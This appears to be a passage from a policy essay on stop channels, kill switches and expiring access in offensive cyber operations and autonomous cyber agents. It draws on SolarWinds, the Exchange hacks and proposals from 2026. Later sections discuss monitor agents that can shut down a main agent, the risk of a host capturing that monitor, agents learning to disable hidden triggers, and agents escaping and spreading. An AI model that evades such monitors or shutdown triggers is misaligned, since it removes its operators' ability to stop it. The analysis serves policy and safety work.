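A stop channel connects the system to its operator. Investigators may be able to trace the connection, and the target may be able to take it over. These risks depend on the design. A remote off switch and a lease on a foothold both need messages to reach the target's network. A lease at the operator's own gateway doesn't, although the gateway itself makes the operation easier to trace. A fixed expiry date needs no messages, so secrecy is not a good reason to omit one.

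Control also competes with speed and intensity. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that the three are negatively correlated in cyber operations, so an operator who wants more of one usually has to accept less of the others. Maschmeyer concludes from the Russia-Ukraine conflict that this limits the strategic value of cyber operations. Healey (2022) objects that the conclusion ignores several key factors. Even if Healey is right, a commander who believes in the trade-off has a reason to cut controls when time is short.

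Discovery can suddenly shorten the time an attacker has to prepare. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) calls restraint a luxury that takes considerable time and energy to prepare. A group that expects to lose its access soon may rush, make coding errors and leave out a kill switch. It also has less reason to be careful, since the victims are about to find it anyway.

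The 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange servers probably began as a limited spying campaign, according to *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021). In late February, the Chinese hackers learned that Microsoft was about to fix the flaws they were using. They then searched practically the whole internet for vulnerable servers and broke into every one they could before the fix came out.

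Some countries may even want the opposite of a safe state. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its country's government or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such an agent treats a lost link as a possible signal to attack, so a lease that stopped it when the link was lost would defeat its purpose.

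### Reasons to include it

Fear of the response is probably a state's strongest reason to keep control of a cyber operation. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), which draws on 34 interviews with practitioners and researchers, says operators rarely try to comply fully with international norms but do weigh political consequences and the risk of retaliation. It lists seven "red flags" that should prompt a firm response from the affected state. The seventh is lacking or losing control, for example by releasing a worm without a reliable kill switch or leaving behind access that others can use. The report adds that a state may be justified in disabling such a worm before it takes full effect, so an operator who omits a reliable kill switch could lose the mission.

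An accident can also start a conflict that nobody wanted. Adams and colleagues point out that spying and sabotage use much the same techniques until the final step. If a spying tool crashes a power company's computers, the victim may reasonably take the crash for an attack.

An uncontrolled program can also spread back to the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did when it hit Russia's state oil company. Adams and colleagues say Russia lets ransomware gangs flourish if they avoid targets in Russia and its allies, so even criminals have a selfish reason to limit where their software goes.

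Every extra copy of an agent gives somebody another chance to capture the operator's tools. DGAP notes that other attackers have reused techniques from Stuxnet. If an agent carries exploits for previously unknown flaws into thousands of networks, the operator could lose years of work when one careful administrator finds it. A contractor that loses control of an agent may also lose its legal protection.

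Operators also want to end an operation cleanly, which in espionage means leaving no trace. Out of self-interest, they may therefore build a system that stops reliably but also erases the evidence its victims need.

### SolarWinds as a test case

The SolarWinds operation, which GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, is the best evidence that restraint can serve the attacker. In 2020 the hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Alperovitch and Ward say the hackers then sent a kill switch to 99% of their potential victims, permanently giving up access to them. They probably did this because using fewer networks made them harder to notice. By some estimates they stayed in their chosen networks for close to nine months.

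About five months after the discovery, SolarWinds reported that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version and that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100. The hackers therefore left more than 99% of the customers alone. But they cannot have switched off 99% of 18,000 working backdoors, because some customers never installed the update and others ran it on servers without internet access, where it could not contact the hackers.

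The backdoor's stop mechanism later helped the defenders. In December 2020 the security company FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to take over a domain that the backdoor contacted. They set the domain to send a reply that made the backdoor shut itself down (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). Operators fear that defenders will use a stop channel this way, but here it did the hackers little harm. FireEye had already exposed the operation, and it warned that the shutdown would not remove the hackers from networks where they had set up other ways in, which they had done quickly in the intrusions it had seen.

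The hackers therefore showed much more restraint with networks they did not want than with those they did. They also had to send an order to close the unwanted backdoors, so if they had lost contact first, those backdoors would have stayed open until somebody else closed them. SolarWinds shows that an attacker may close surplus access to protect an operation, but it provides little evidence that one would let a valuable operation stop when the link fails.

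### The principles in "Responsible Cyber Offense"

Adams and colleagues want the United States to seek reciprocal agreements with Russia and China against careless techniques. They reason that no rival will give up a powerful method altogether, but one might stop using it carelessly. Some of their six principles serve an operator's interests much more than others.

| Principle | Reason to follow it | Reason to ignore it |
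|---|---|---|
| Test tools before use | A crash can expose the operation | Testing takes time, and real networks teach more |
| Avoid indiscriminate targeting | Fewer intrusions are harder to notice | Access may be about to disappear |
| Avoid prohibited targets at every stage | Harming a hospital invites retaliation | A poorly secured medical device may be a convenient stepping stone |
| Constrain automation | The program is less likely to run wild | It may not reach isolated networks |
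| Keep others out of backdoors | The operator keeps its access to itself | Good locks take time to build |
| Oversee design and operations | Leaders get fewer surprises | Approval slows the work |

A patient spy would mostly follow the principles on targeting and backdoors anyway. The principle on testing is less attractive than it seems, since DGAP says Russia and Iran have used neighbouring countries as testing grounds for their cyber weapons. The operator probably gives up the most by constraining automation, which is also the principle closest to a safe state. Adams and colleagues say an operator should be able to stop a worm "at all times", and after a lost link, only a worm that stops by default would meet that standard.

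DGAP rejects the idea of responsible cyber offence, arguing that states should put defence first because all offensive cyber operations are destabilising. DGAP may be right about the practice as a whole, but states are unlikely to give it up, and a victim is still better off if the intruder's access expires.

The Atlantic Council proposes that states promise not to release worms that exploit widespread flaws, or at least agree to build a kill switch into any such worm and let a body of experts verify the code. It also warns that disrupting hostile groups more often may lead them to automate more, so that their programs keep spreading without a command server. Taking down those servers could therefore leave attackers with even less control over their programs.

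### The 2026 proposals

Some proposals from 2026 call for the governments that would operate these systems to fund fail-safe research. They also call for a minister or comparably senior official to review written evidence that the system is safe enough before authorising high-risk operations.

Research is the easier part to accept, because making a safe state less burdensome gives even a selfish operator a reason to use it. One idea is a hidden trigger known only to the operator. The operator would still have to deliver it to the agent secretly, and the agent must not learn to disable it. Another idea is a separate monitoring agent that can shut down the main one. The monitor would work without a link to the operator and would end the operation if in doubt. But if both agents run on a stranger's machine, whoever controls the machine may control the monitor too.

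Senior authorisation gives the decision to someone who has to answer for a diplomatic crisis, which the team running the operation may not have to do. But there is strong pressure to let commanders decide. War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours, and that authority should be delegated to commanders. A workable compromise would be for a minister to approve the operating envelope and the fallback in advance, and for commanders to decide when to act within them. This would not work if commanders could also remove the fallback to save time.

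### Preparing for agents without a safe state

Dubber and Lazar classify military cyber agents as a catastrophic risk, meaning an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses. They argue that states build these agents to gain leverage over rivals by threatening electricity, fuel and water. In their view, competition then pushes states to deploy the agents before testing is complete, which makes an agent more likely to escape and spread.

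The first two steps are plausible because they need only ordinary rivalry. Uncontrolled spread is less certain because a large model would run slowly on scattered machines. Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that agents are too fragile to work alone by pointing out that network traffic is easier to interpret than a battlefield because it follows precise rules. The Zero Energy results have since strengthened that answer, at least for a network without active defenders.

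They recommend that states never give autonomous cyber agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them, and that researchers weigh the risks before publishing models or training code. A government that wants to keep its tools secret has reason to follow the first recommendation, but one that uses proxies so that it can deny involvement has less reason to.

The advice on infrastructure applies whatever the attacker's motives. Utilities and governments should keep offline copies of critical records, manual signalling, and recovery procedures that work without a trusted network. Operators have neglected these measures because of the cost and because they trusted their outer defences. The measures would also help against an ordinary worm or a criminal gang, which makes them the safest investment among the proposals.

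### Whom the rules could bind

| Operator | What could bind it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State | Agreements, its own approval rules, fear of retaliation | Secrecy |
| Authorised tester | The client's contract and consent | The client may not know what to ask for |
| AI laboratory | Regulators, partners, public pressure | Testing may be exempt from the law |
| Criminal | Almost nothing it would agree to | It hides from every authority that could check |

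Authorised testers have the simplest reasons to build in a safe state. They have a client's permission, gain little from hiding, and could lose their business if a test spread to another company. AI laboratories are in a similar position, though their tests may push a model much harder. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes that developers keep offensive agents in audited cyber ranges, assign each version to a release tier according to its measured ability, and release only the defensive agents that the offensive ones help train. These restrictions would suit laboratories and some testers, but a penetration tester eventually has to work on the client's real network.

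Criminals will mostly ignore such rules. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own proposal, which places duties on those who produce and use measurements of AI capability, and concludes that restricting access to models remains necessary for people who won't comply. Those restrictions delay criminals, but they cannot add a safe state to a system that a criminal has already built.

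### Could anyone check the promise?

A government could promise to build in a safe state and then leave it out. Inspectors would need to see the software to check, but this would show them the undisclosed flaws it exploits. They could then repair those flaws, and the weapon would stop working. Dubber and Lazar give this as a reason to doubt that a ban could be verified.

Inspecting only the limiter would avoid part of this problem. Inspectors could test a gateway and its lease with a harmless program in place of the agent, without learning which flaws the agent exploits. But they could not know whether the operator uses the same gateway on real missions or has a second system without one.

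Inspection can also help an opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and warns that an adversary might trick them into staying locked during a real attack. Similarly, a defender who knew what makes an agent halt could imitate those conditions to stop it. This gives a military operator another reason to keep the design secret.

Victims can check some of an attacker's promises afterwards, because analysts who capture a foothold can often see whether it has an expiry date, whether a third party could use it and how far it could spread. Adams and colleagues argue that such evidence can support norms against reckless behaviour, provided governments judge a group by its pattern of operations rather than by one misfire. DGAP counters that outsiders can hardly ever tell responsible behaviour from a wish to stay hidden. That is a serious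 problem for judging motives, but an expired foothold is closed whatever its maker intended.

Such evidence covers only what the system leaves on other people's machines. A lease at the operator's gateway leaves no trace there, and victims may never find the most careful operations. Governments would therefore be better at proving that a safe state was missing than at confirming that one existed.

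How victims respond to an attack affects what operators build next. Alperovitch and Ward warned that punishing the SolarWinds hackers too harshly would remove the incentive for restraint. They wanted a stronger response to the Exchange attack, starting with a private demand that China remove the remaining web shells. Consistently responding less harshly to controlled operations would reward control even when nobody can inspect it beforehand, but only if the victim can identify the operator.

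Safe states are far more practical to check in systems run by testers and laboratories than in those run by governments. A client can require a stop drill in the contract, choose when to cut the link, and watch its own network to see whether the traffic ends. A laboratory can let an outside auditor run the same drill in a sealed range. Neither the tester nor the laboratory has to reveal a secret weapon to a rival, so clients and regulators could require this evidence now, without waiting for governments to reach an agreement.
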